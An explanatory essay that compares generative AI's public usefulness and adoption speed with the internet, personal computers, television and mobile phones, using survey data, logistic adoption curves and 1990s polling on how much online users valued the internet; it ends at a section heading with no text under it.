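# How useful the public finds AI, compared with the internet and mobile phones

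## General-purpose technologies and the claim about AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed or spoken requests. Economists and the companies that build these systems often rank it with electricity, the internet and the mobile phone, among the few inventions that change how a whole economy works. A common reply is that the comparison does not hold for ordinary people, because anyone could see what the internet or a mobile phone was good for, while current AI impresses programmers, scientists and investors but gives most other people little that they would miss.

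That reply combines a claim about history with one about the present, and either could be wrong without the other. AI may do little for laypeople today, but mobile phones may also have done little for them in their first years. Alternatively, the older technologies may have been obvious successes and AI may be one too, in which case people's complaints about it may concern something other than its usefulness.

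Two 2026 assessments of how useful AI is to ordinary Americans reach opposite conclusions. *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, a research note from the US polling firm Verasight, takes fast adoption as a sign of the tools' "relatively obvious utility" to the average American. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that "most people have no super tangible new goods" thanks to AI.

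The writer Cal Newport agrees with Lambert. In *Who Asked For This?*, he wrote that for ordinary users a chatbot is mostly a wordier Google, useful but probably less of an improvement to their lives than the iPod was in the early 2000s. One reader objected that nobody had demanded a thousand songs in their pocket until the iPod existed. Another said they had wanted exactly that, after putting up with a five-disc CD player and a lot of rewinding of tapes. These readers lived through the same launch twenty-five years ago and disagree about whether the iPod's value was obvious beforehand. That suggests some caution about such memories, though a comment thread proves nothing about AI or iPods.

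### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave it three characteristics in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, the technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Electricity has all three characteristics. Microwave ovens are in most kitchens and have improved, but they do not qualify because few industries have reorganized themselves around them.

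The internet also qualifies as a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (National Science Board, 2018) lists it with steam engines, electricity and semiconductors. Clarke, Qiang and Xu (2015), in *The Internet as a general-purpose technology*, used data on firms around the world and found that those with better internet access and more intensive use had substantially higher growth and productivity. This held for high-tech and low-tech industries, exporters and non-exporters, and firms of every size, and the link was strongest for small firms. Firms that are doing well may also buy more internet service, so the pattern does not prove that the internet caused the gains, but its breadth is what one would expect of a general-purpose technology.

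In the same data, Clarke and colleagues found no robust relation between cellular service and how well firms did. Mobile phones can still be useful in ways that company accounts don't show, such as letting a parent ring home from a broken-down car.

Part of the trouble is that "mobile phone" covers both the portable telephone of the 1980s and 1990s, which did one thing, and the smartphone, a pocket computer that runs other people's programs. Bresnahan, Davis and Yin (2015), in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, argue that any new industry built on a shared platform has elements of a general-purpose technology, because each new application can reuse components that others have already paid for. An app developer did not have to invent the phone, the network or the online store. Apple added apps to its store in July 2008, starting with 500, and by May 2013 users had downloaded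 fifty billion. Bresnahan and colleagues also note that the industry behind a general-purpose technology may not know even its main uses at first. If sellers do not know what a technology will mostly be used for, its full value is unlikely to be obvious to buyers, though they may well see one good use.

Over three years, economists have grown more confident that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early estimate of how many jobs language models might affect, argued that these models (the systems behind chatbots) meet all three criteria, but acknowledged that it had no systematic measure of how many people were using them. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, argued that it was too early to say. It applied a stricter test from Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, which also requires a general-purpose technology to be a single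 recognisable technology, and argued that language models are not one. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a June 2025 working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that generative AI appeared to meet all three criteria. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics published that September, says without qualification that generative AI is a general-purpose technology.

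In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) assessed generative AI against each criterion for a general-purpose technology and found "suggestive evidence" that it qualifies.

Of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, improvement is the easiest to show for AI. A $299 graphics processor from 2024, the kind of chip that AI runs on, did about fifty times as many calculations per second as a $349 one from 2007. Researchers also found ways to roughly halve the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months, at least through 2024.

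How widely AI has spread is harder to measure. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms were using AI of any kind in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in the samples. The Census sample represents all US firms, very few of which are large corporations, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards big companies.

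Their leading example of a further invention is ChatGPT itself. Before it, using one of OpenAI's language models meant writing a Python program or finding the OpenAI Playground website. ChatGPT let people use a model by having a conversation with it. By this account, the product that most people think of as AI is one invention that the underlying technology made possible, and there is no particular reason to think it will be the most important one.

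None of this settles the argument about laypeople, although both sides sometimes write as if it did. The three criteria concern breadth, improvement and further invention, and none requires the public to notice anything. *AI and the Economy* points out that the greatest economic effect of such technologies often comes from secondary innovations. These tend to reach the public under other names, and someone who takes a new medicine does not usually know or care what software helped to find it. So a technology can be general-purpose and still leave most people indifferent for a long time. The mobile phone suggests that the reverse is also possible, since people valued it even though it barely registered in the performance of firms. It is therefore a mistake to infer that people must be benefiting from AI because economists compare it to electricity, or to reject that comparison because one's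 acquaintances don't care about AI.

### When each technology reached the public

Comparisons of this kind depend a good deal on the starting date chosen for each technology. The sensible choice is the date when ordinary people could first get it, which for all three was well after its invention.

Ameritech Mobile Communications, now AT&T, opened the first cellular network in the United States in Chicago on October 13, 1983, according to National Geographic's *Oct 13, 1983 CE*. McElfresh (2023), who was AT&T's chief operations officer and had reason to claim the opposite, writes in *40 Years Ago, AT&T Launched Commercial Cellular Service* that few people realized at the time how much it would change their lives.

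The internet has no such opening day. The US National Science Foundation set up a network called NSFNET in 1985 to connect university researchers to five supercomputer sites. On April 30, 1995, the foundation shut down the network's backbone, its main long-distance link, and left the traffic to private companies. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende 2015) describes rapid growth in commercial use soon afterward. Companies were already selling internet access before then, so the choice of 1995 is partly a convention. Starting a few years earlier is also reasonable, but would probably make the internet's rise look slower.

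Generative AI reached the public on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI (2022) put ChatGPT online as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2023). ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

By these dates, generative AI is four years old in December 2026. Mobile phones were that age in late 1987 and the commercial internet in spring 1999. People who say AI has nothing to match their phone are usually thinking of a recent smartphone, but mobile phones began almost four decades before generative AI.

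AI has also become more than a chatbot in its four years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The problem had been open for 167 years. Programmers now hand whole jobs, such as finding faults and running tests, to AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks by themselves. People still choose the problems and have to make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

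AI systems can now do some difficult things, so doubt about their value to laypeople has to rest on whether difficult things are what most people want done. UnHerd (2026) made roughly this point in August, saying that AI would rapidly drive scientific breakthroughs but that its role in the lives of people outside science and mathematics was still unclear.

### Use, usefulness and approval

A lot of the disagreement comes from running together four questions that one could ask about any person and any technology:

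- Do they use it?
- Do they find it useful, meaning that it helps them do something they want to do?
- Do they think it makes their own life better, all things considered?
- Do they think it is good for society?

The same person can answer these questions differently. Someone who drives to work each day may find the car indispensable for getting there, hate the commute, and vote for fewer cars. A student can use a chatbot for every essay, find it very useful for finishing them, and suspect that he is learning less. People can also use a thing without finding it useful. One of Newport's readers, who may well count as an AI user in the next survey, described a new policy at work that began "AI is not optional" and did not explain what employees were supposed to use it for.

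Researchers have measured whether people find a technology useful for longer than they have measured the other three. Fred Davis studied why office workers took up some computer programs and ignored others. He introduced the concept of perceived usefulness, which is how far a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. He paired it with perceived ease of use, which is how far the person believes that using the system would be free of effort. These two beliefs form the core of the technology acceptance model. According to *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023), they shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention predicts whether the person takes it up.

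Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested whether people use software more when they find it useful and easy to use. The two studies covered 152 users and four programs, and measured perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use with six questions each. In the first study, usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people reported using a program, compared with 0.45 for ease of use (0 would mean no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Squaring these correlations shows that usefulness accounted statistically for about 40% of the variation in reported use, and ease of use for about 20%. In the second study, where people predicted their own future use, the correlations were 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use.

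After further analysis, Davis suspected that ease of use affects whether people use a program largely by changing how useful they think it is, so people who struggle with a program come to think it does less for them. This matters for AI because people who say "I haven't found a use for it" may have no use for the tool or may never have learned how to ask it for things, and they may not be able to tell which.

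The concept of perceived usefulness has limits here. Davis relied on people's own reports of their use and defined usefulness by performance at work, while most of the argument about AI and the public concerns life in general. Perceived usefulness is also a belief, so people can overrate a tool that wastes their time or fail to notice that a tool saves them time.

Still, the distinction makes Verasight's results much easier to interpret. In its survey, which ran from December 22, 2025 to January 6, 2026, 64% of American adults had used an AI tool in the past month. Asked why they did not use AI, 48% of non-users said they had not found a use for it and 37% said they did not trust it; only 3% mentioned cost. Yet 56% of all adults felt at least somewhat anxious about the rise of AI, and 42% were excited about its possibilities. Adults under 30, the group most likely to use AI, were also the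 most anxious, with 28% strongly agreeing that its rise made them anxious, compared with 22% of all adults. That age group is hard to explain if people use AI because they like where it is going. In *The people do not yearn for automation*, Willison (2026) recommends an essay by the journalist Nilay Patel that starts from the same puzzle of why AI is unpopular while ChatGPT's usage keeps climbing.

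Fast adoption partly supports the claim of "relatively obvious utility". It is decent evidence that many people find AI useful for something, since few would return to a chatbot every week for no reason. It is weaker evidence than the same adoption rate would have been for television, because a family in 1950 had to buy a set. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out that ChatGPT is just a website and that nobody needs a thousand-dollar device to try it, though he is otherwise undecided about how encouraging its adoption is. Adoption is almost no evidence of whether people think AI has made their lives better, which is closer to what Lambert means by tangible new goods. Verasight and Lambert could both be right about someone who asks a chatbot something most days and gets a decent answer, but would struggle to name anything in their life that has changed.

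## How fast each technology spread

Verasight reasons from speed to usefulness, so its argument can be no better than its measurement of speed. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow at first, while few people have heard of the thing, then fast, then slow again as it runs out of people who want it and can get it. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve:

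A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, meaning the percentage of a population that uses the technology at all. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising. The midpoint, m, is the date when adoption reaches half of K and is rising fastest. The rate, r, determines how quickly adoption rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is 11 years when r is 0.4 per year and 5.5 years when r is 0.8.

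The formula has no term for price, quality or satisfaction, so even a close fit to the curve doesn't show why people adopted a technology.

### The survey behind most comparisons

The most careful comparison is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). It uses an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that Bick and Blandin have run since 2020, and to which they and Deming added questions about generative AI in 2024. Each wave collects about 5,000 responses. Respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys, and they earn between $1.65 and $2.75 for this one (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*). The economists weight the answers to match the government's monthly labor force survey on characteristics such as age, education and occupation.

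People who fill in online surveys for money may be keener on software than other people. To check, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. In the online survey, 29% were using it in August and November. The comparison is loose because the surveys took place months apart and asked somewhat different questions, but it does not suggest that the online respondents were unusually keen on AI.

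For comparing AI with earlier technologies, the survey's wording matters more than its panel. In October 1984 the Census Bureau started asking Americans whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Bick and colleagues copied those questions, replacing "a computer" with "Generative AI" and "at home" with "outside your job". They count anyone who says yes to either question as a user. Respondents first read a definition that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. In 2024 about a quarter said they had never heard of generative AI, and they skipped the remaining questions, so the survey would miss anyone who had used such a tool without recognizing the description.

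The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) first reported that 39.4% of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2024. An October 2025 revision by Bick and colleagues gives 45% for late 2024, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, now gives 44.6% for August 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 54.6% for August 2025, up ten points in a year. The figure for May 2026 is 61.8%. The revision to the first figure was about as large as six months of growth, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as accurate to the nearest point.

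Pew's polling shows a similar pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% the year before, although Pew changed its question in between.

Bick and colleagues compare technologies at equal ages by counting from each one's first mass-market product. They date generative AI from November 2022, the internet from April 1995, and the personal computer (PC) from August 1981, when IBM launched its PC. Even on the original, lower figure, about 39% of working-age Americans used generative AI within two years. The internet was at about 20% in its second year and took roughly five years to reach 40%. The PC was at 20% in its third year and took about twelve years to reach 40%. Generative AI passed 60% in three and a half years, while the internet passed it in about its seventh year.

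Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the PC comes from use outside work. In the original 2024 figures, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT appeared, while 25% had used a computer at work three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. Drafts of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* up to October 2025 therefore described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's, but the version published in *Management Science* (2026) describes it as faster. The change fits the upward revision in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, where Bick, Blandin and Deming now put use at work at 33% in August 2024 and 31% that November. Depending on the edition of the data, generative AI either matched the PC at work or spread modestly faster.

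### Where the curve might level off

The fast early spread of a technology does not show how many people will eventually use it, as simple arithmetic on the survey figures can demonstrate.

On a logistic curve, the ratio of people who use a technology to people who could still adopt it grows by the same factor, e^r, every year. This ratio is A/(K − A), where A is the share of people who use the technology and K is the ceiling on that share. For a given ceiling, two observations are therefore enough to draw the whole curve.

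If everyone eventually uses generative AI, K is 100%. The ratio of users to non-users was 44.6/55.4, or 0.81, in August 2024 and 54.6/45.4, or 1.20, a year later. It grew by a factor of 1.49, so r is about 0.40. At that pace, the ratio would reach 1.63 after nine more months, and the adoption rate in May 2026 would be 61.9%.

If a fifth of people will never use AI, K is 80%, and the ratio rises from 44.6/35.4, or 1.26, to 54.6/25.4, or 2.15. The ratio grows faster, with r at about 0.53, but use approaches a lower ceiling, and the forecast for May 2026 is 61.0%.

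| Date | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with an 80% ceiling | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| August 2025 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| May 2026 | 61.9% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| August 2028 | 80% | 73% | |
| August 2030 | 90% | 78% | |

The survey figure is nearer to the first forecast, but this is very weak evidence for that forecast. With 5,000 respondents, chance alone can move the result by more than a point either way, and the rise from one quarter to the next has varied between 1.4 and 3.9 points. A straight line through the same two observations, with no ceiling, predicts 62.1%. The data are consistent both with AI becoming as universal as the telephone and with a fifth of the country never adopting it, and will remain so for another couple of years.

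The data are evidence against a very low ceiling. With a ceiling of 65%, the same method would have predicted 59% adoption for May 2026, nearly three points too low. Adoption shows no sign yet of slowing, and rose by 9.9 points in the year to May 2026, the same as in the year to August 2025. The ceiling, K, could also change, because it depends on what the product does and costs at the time.

### Start dates, and an error about television

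The choice of starting date considerably changes the size of AI's lead, but hardly changes which technology spread faster. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly from ChatGPT's answers to a question about them. If the PC's starting date is moved to 1977, when three popular home computers (the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80) went on sale, 1984 becomes its seventh year instead of its third, and its spread looks even slower. Generative AI would be as slow as the internet in reaching 60% only if its starting date were moved to about 2019, when hardly anyone outside research had used a language model.

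Verasight says television ownership reached 65% of Americans in late 1950, six years after the technology reached the masses, and concludes that AI has spread about twice as fast. Census Bureau and Nielsen figures do not support that date. The Census Bureau's *Heating Equipment and Type of Heating and Cooking Fuel*, a set of tables from the 1950 Census that also covers televisions, reports them in 12.0% of homes. Nielsen's *Total & TV Households* gives 9.0% for 1950 and 64.5% for 1955. The Census Bureau's *History and the Census* also gives 65% for 1955, though another sentence on the same page gives that figure for 1960.

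Verasight is therefore off by about five years. Its starting point, about 1944, is also odd, because electronics firms had turned to military work during the Second World War. A better starting point is 1946, when about 8,000 American families had a television, according to the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets*. Television took nine years from then to reach 65%, while AI took a little over three, so the correction strengthens Verasight's headline.

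Television spread slowly at first, then gained 55 percentage points in five years. That is 11 points a year, slightly more than generative AI is gaining now. About 940,000 families had a set in 1949, 3.9 million in 1950, 15.3 million in 1952 and 30.7 million in 1955. The early growth was slow partly because a federal freeze stopped the authorization of new television stations from September 1948 to July 1952. A set was not much use to a family out of range of a signal, which probably helps to explain why 15.7% of urban homes had one in 1950 but only 2.7% of farms did.

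Television figures count households, while most AI figures count individuals. One set counts a whole family as users, which makes television look more widely adopted by comparison. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, over half of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. This household figure should be higher than the share of individuals who use AI, but it is not clearly above the 52% that Bick and colleagues found in May 2025. Differences between the surveys may be hiding the gap.

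Verasight claims that AI gained as many users in two years as cell phones did in eight. It seems to have started counting after the launch of each technology, since ChatGPT was three years old when Verasight ran its survey and mobile phones had been on sale in Chicago since 1983. The Census Bureau reports that 36.3% of American households owned a cell phone in 1998, fifteen years after that launch, an age generative AI will reach in 2037.

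The American curve for mobile phones also comes from a country where most homes already had a landline, so a mobile phone mainly added convenience. In many poorer countries, a mobile was a family's first telephone. How fast a technology spreads depends partly on what it replaces, and people already had search engines when chatbots arrived.

### What counts as using AI, and how often

In surveys from the past year, estimates of the share of Americans who use AI range from half to three quarters. Most of these estimates are probably accurate for what each survey measured.

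The highest figure, three in four Americans, comes from Wham's *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026), written for a trade association of technology companies. It counts everyone who has ever used generative AI, including people who tried it once in 2023 and never went back. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% use chatbots. Other surveys measure use in the past month or the past week. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% had used an AI service in the past week.

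Estimates of daily use vary even more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which brings together several surveys, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users used them daily (24% of adults, out of the 49% who used them at all). Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that only 8% of adults were using AI on six or more days a week in March 2026.

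| Source | Date | What counted as use | Users | Daily users, as a share of everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wham | November 2026 | Ever used generative AI | 75% | 30% |
| Verasight | December 2025 to January 2026 | Used AI tools in the past month | 64% | 26% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May 2026 | Uses generative AI, for work or otherwise | 62% | about 15% |
| Ipsos and Edelman | Spring 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% | 8% (six days or more) |
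| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Uses chatbots | 49% | 24% |

Pew and Stanford report different shares of daily users partly because they count users differently. Pew's 49% are people who think of themselves as using chatbots, and a narrower group like that will contain a higher proportion of regular users. Dividing Pew's daily users by Stanford's 62% instead lowers the daily share from half to about 39%. This adjustment is rough because Pew surveyed adults of all ages.

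The rest of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define "daily". Pew asked about people's habits and counted as daily users those who answered about once a day, several times a day or almost constantly. Bick and colleagues, whose survey is one of Stanford's sources, asked about the previous week, and the highest option for use at work was "every workday last week". Someone who uses ChatGPT most days but didn't use it last Sunday could answer "about once a day" to Pew but wouldn't count as having used it every day of the previous week. In the original 2024 data, 39.6% of working-age adults used generative AI at all, and 9.2% had used it every day of the previous week. Daily users were therefore just under a quarter of all users, much like Stanford's figure.

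Levels depend so much on wording that changes within one series are more informative. In Edelman's series, the share of near-daily users rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos recruits the panel for these polls by postal address, and the October wave had 2,015 adults. Ipsos also lists a fictitious AI service among the real ones and removes anyone who claims to use it. With samples of that size, an 11-point rise is not due to sampling error. If these figures are right, intensity of use grew much faster than adoption over those months, and the figure of "a quarter of users" may already be out of date.

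All of these survey questions miss some AI use. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. According to Stanford's monitor, surveys of this kind may also miss AI inside other products, such as autocomplete. This hardly affects a comparison with the PC, because people in 1984 knew when they were using a computer. It matters more for claims about who benefits from AI, because people can get an answer from AI without being counted as users or giving AI any credit.

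Hours of use are a stricter measure than days of use. Of the workers who used generative AI in 2024, about a third used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, and a fifth for less than fifteen minutes. From answers like these, the St. Louis Fed first estimated that people were using generative AI during 0.5% to 3.5% of all American working hours. By 2025, Bick and colleagues estimated the range at 2.0% to 8.1%. The ranges are wide because respondents choose between broad bands, such as one to four hours a day.

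AI use is also limited within each occupation. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used it, but in only one out of six did more than 70%. No task passed 70%. The researchers call this "widespread but shallow". People with the same job title, doing the same task, often differ on whether to use AI for it. Those who had used it for longer used it for more tasks, which would fit a technology that takes some learning before people get much benefit from it.

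Surveys differ on whether use of AI at work is still rising. According to Stanford's monitor, one series, by Hartley and colleagues, recently fell, while those from Gallup and from Bick and colleagues kept rising towards 50%.

### Price, and what a steep curve proves

Using a PC at home in the early 1980s meant buying an expensive machine. Going online in the 1990s meant buying a modem and paying a provider by the month or by the minute, and early mobile phone users paid similar bills. Evans points out that ChatGPT's users need no new device. Bick and colleagues note that 96.8% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access in 2022. AI therefore spread quickly partly because the internet and the smartphone had already given nearly everyone a screen and a connection.

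Price changes what an adoption rate means. Suppose people adopt a technology when it is worth more to them than the money and effort it takes. If it takes almost none of either, 62% adoption shows that 62% of people get something out of it, but that could be worth a dollar a year to them or a thousand. If it costs several hundred dollars, 20% adoption shows that a fifth of people value it at several hundred dollars or more. We don't learn how much the other four fifths value it, and many of them might have been delighted with a free version. These two percentages therefore can't show which technology is more useful.

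Comparing home and work use gives a rough test of whether price held back the home computer. Office workers in 1984 did not usually pay for the computers on their desks, and at work the PC and generative AI spread at broadly similar speeds. At home, where users did pay for the computer, AI spread much faster. This is consistent with price having slowed the PC, but it is not conclusive, because a computer in 1984 was probably less useful to a household than to an office, which would produce the same pattern. Employers were paying for the office machines, however, so a quarter of workers having one by the third year is stronger evidence of value than the same share using a chatbot that may have been free.

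Slow adoption of the older technologies likewise does not show that people saw no use for them. Only about a third of American households had a cell phone after fifteen years, but the rest may have thought one would be useful and been put off by the price.

Repeated use is better evidence of usefulness than adoption, because it takes more of people's time. Nearly nine in ten users of generative AI return to it every week, though some may do so because their employer requires it. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary people find no use for AI. It is much weaker evidence against the view of Lambert and Newport, who think the uses are real but small, because a free tool that offers a small convenience could spread just as fast.

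## What people said when the internet and mobile phones were new

Adoption figures don't show how much people benefited from a technology, so it is useful to know what users said at the time. American pollsters began asking about the internet when only one in seven adults went online, and they repeated several of their questions as it spread. The record for mobile phones is less complete, and phone companies paid for much of it.

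### Online users in 1995

The fullest early survey is *Technology in the American Household* (1995), by the Times Mirror Center, which soon became the Pew Research Center. In May and June 1995, interviewers telephoned 3,603 randomly chosen adults and then 402 more people who went online, for a total of 997 online users. Going online included using e-mail, bulletin boards and subscription services such as America Online and CompuServe, as well as the internet itself, and 14% of adults did at least one of these.

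When interviewers asked these users how much they would miss going online if they no longer could, 32% said "a lot", 34% "some", 19% "not much" and 14% "not at all". The share who said "a lot" was much higher for other things: 63% of home computer users said it about their computer, 58% of newspaper readers about their paper, and 54% of cable subscribers about their cable television.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internet because the newspaper question went only to regular readers, while the online question went to anyone who ever went online, including people who did so once a month. Of those who used an online service most days, 53% would have missed it a lot, about the same as for cable. But these frequent users made up only 3% of the population.

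Most online users did not go online every day. The share who did was 20% among subscribers to online services and about a quarter among all online users, close to the share of generative AI users who used it daily in 2024. Only 8% had bought anything online in the past month, and 30% got news online at least once a week. E-mail was the only online activity that many of them did regularly. Just over half used it every week and 23% every day, and of those who e-mailed friends and family, 59% said they were in touch more often because of it.

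Of the people who subscribed to an online service, 92% were very or fairly satisfied with it. Among all online users, 30% wanted to spend more time online, while 7% thought they spent too much. They liked the internet but could have done without it, or as the Times Mirror Center put it in a heading, it was "Popular But Not Yet Indispensable". This is close to what Newport says about chatbots.

### Did users grow attached, or did the unimpressed leave?

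In October 1996 the Pew Research Center asked 1,003 online users the same question. Of those who had started going online within the previous six months, 24% said they would miss it a lot, compared with 55% of those who had started more than three years earlier.

People may have needed a few years to discover what the internet was good for, but there are two other possible explanations. People who went online in 1993 were unusual, and may have been keener from their first day. And people who got nothing out of the internet and wouldn't miss it may have already quit, so a survey of online users would not have included them.

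Pew went back to internet users whom the Times Mirror Center had interviewed in 1995. It re-interviewed 194 who were still online and found another 197 who were not, so about half of the users it reached had stopped using the internet within sixteen months. Many said they had lost their access, but a significant number said they had no use for the internet or no interest in it.

Quitting on that scale could raise the share of users who would miss the internet a lot, even if nobody changed their mind about it. Of a hundred new users, 24 would miss it a lot. If 50 of the other 76 quit, those 24 would make up 48% of the remaining users. If 56 quit, they would make up 55%, the same share as among Pew's veterans. This is the extreme case, because it assumes that none of the people who quit would have missed the internet a lot. Those who lost their access along with a job or a college place might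 have missed it a good deal, so the real effect of quitting must have been smaller.

Some people also changed their minds. Of the re-interviewed users who had said in 1995 that they would not miss going online at all, only 21% still felt that way. As a group, the 194 were also going online more often, and more than half of those who had never used e-mail had taken it up. But the 21% figure is based on few people. If 14% of the 194 had given that answer in 1995, as in the full sample, that would be 27 people. They had also picked the lowest option on the scale, so their answers could only move up, and those whose opinion had fallen further had probably dropped out. Experience raised some people's valuation and the unconvinced dropped out, but the panel is too small to show how much each contributed.

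Pew asked again between October 26 and December 1, 1998, when it interviewed 3,184 adults by telephone, including extra internet users. In Pew Research Center's *1998 Technology Survey*, 38% of online users said they would miss going online a lot, up from 34% in 1996 and 32% in 1995. This rise was small compared with the growth in the share of adults who went online, from 14% to about 41% over the same period.

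The overall figure combines longer-term users with newcomers, who kept arriving and were the least attached to the internet. The table shows the groups separately. Pew did not publish a figure for people who had been online for about a year, but the other numbers imply it was around 30%.

| Started going online | Would miss it a lot, 1996 | Share of online users, 1996 | Share of online users, 1998 |
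| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the last 6 months | 24% | 26% | 20% |
| About a year ago | about 30% | 38% | 26% |
| 2 to 3 years ago | 40% | 24% | 34% |
| More than 3 years ago | 55% | 12% | 19% |

If each of these groups had felt the same in 1998 as in 1996, the change in their relative sizes alone would have raised the overall figure from 34% to about 37%. Pew found 38%, and the difference is well within sampling error. People with the same amount of experience seem to have been about as attached to the internet as before, even though there was far more to do online. Perhaps the improvements mattered less than getting used to the internet. Or perhaps the internet did become more valuable, but people who joined later were less keen by temperament, and the two effects cancelled out.

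Figures for home computers suggest that the second of these is at least plausible. In 1994, 65% of people who used a home computer said they would miss it a lot. That fell to 63% in 1995 and 55% in 1998, while the share of adults with a computer at home rose from 31% to 43%. Computers did not get worse in those years, so probably either later buyers had less use for them, or people who could also use one at work felt they could manage without one at home.

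### Approval came before use

People were much more positive when pollsters asked whether the new technologies were a good thing. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports an April and May 1999 survey that asked American adults whether various developments of the previous ten years had been changes for the better. 71% said so of e-mail, 69% of the internet and 66% of cell phones. Three quarters of people under 50 thought the internet was a change for the better, compared with 51% of those aged 65 and over.

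Each question went to only half of the 1,546 people in Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey*, so the ranking of e-mail, the internet and cell phones by positive answers is not very reliable. The negative answers differ more: 9% called e-mail a change for the worse, compared with 18% for the internet and 22% for cell phones. All three were already about as popular as television, which had been in American homes for half a century and which 73% called a change for the better and 21% a change for the worse.

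Many of the people who approved of the internet were not using it. Gallup found that 47% of Americans had recently used it in November 1998 and 54% in February 2000. Even if every user called it a change for the better in 1999, at least 15% of adults must have approved of it without using it. In late 1998, 57% of the people who didn't go online told Pew they were not at all worried about missing out on something, and only 7% worried a great deal.

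CBS News' *Kids And Net*, a telephone poll of 1,165 adults in August 1999, found a similarly positive but lukewarm view of the internet. Asked how important it was for school-age children to be able to use it, 15% said extremely important and 33% very important. Although the internet was all over the news at the time, about half of respondents gave a lower rating, with 38% saying somewhat important and 10% not at all important. Among parents, 54% of those who were online chose one of the top two answers, compared with 40% of those who were not. The question is only a rough guide to how useful adults found the internet, since a parent could value it and still think children had more important things to learn.

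The best evidence for the belief that the internet's value was obvious comes from Gallup, in Moore, in *Americans Say Internet Makes Their Lives Better*. In February 2000, 72% of internet users said that it had made their lives better, 26% that it had made no difference, and just 2% that it had made them worse. This is the question that Lambert's complaint about AI raises, whether people's own lives have improved, and the internet did very well on it before its fifth anniversary as a commercial network. (Asked which they enjoyed more, though, 59% of the same users chose television and 33% the internet.)

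The figure of 72% whose lives were better is consistent with the 38% who would have missed the internet a lot little more than a year earlier, because many others would have missed it "some". Together, the two groups who would have missed it made up 66% of online users in 1995, 71% in 1996 and 68% in 1998. From the beginning, then, about two thirds of the people who went online would have been sorry to lose the internet, though for about half of them the loss would not have been serious.

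### Why people bought mobile phones

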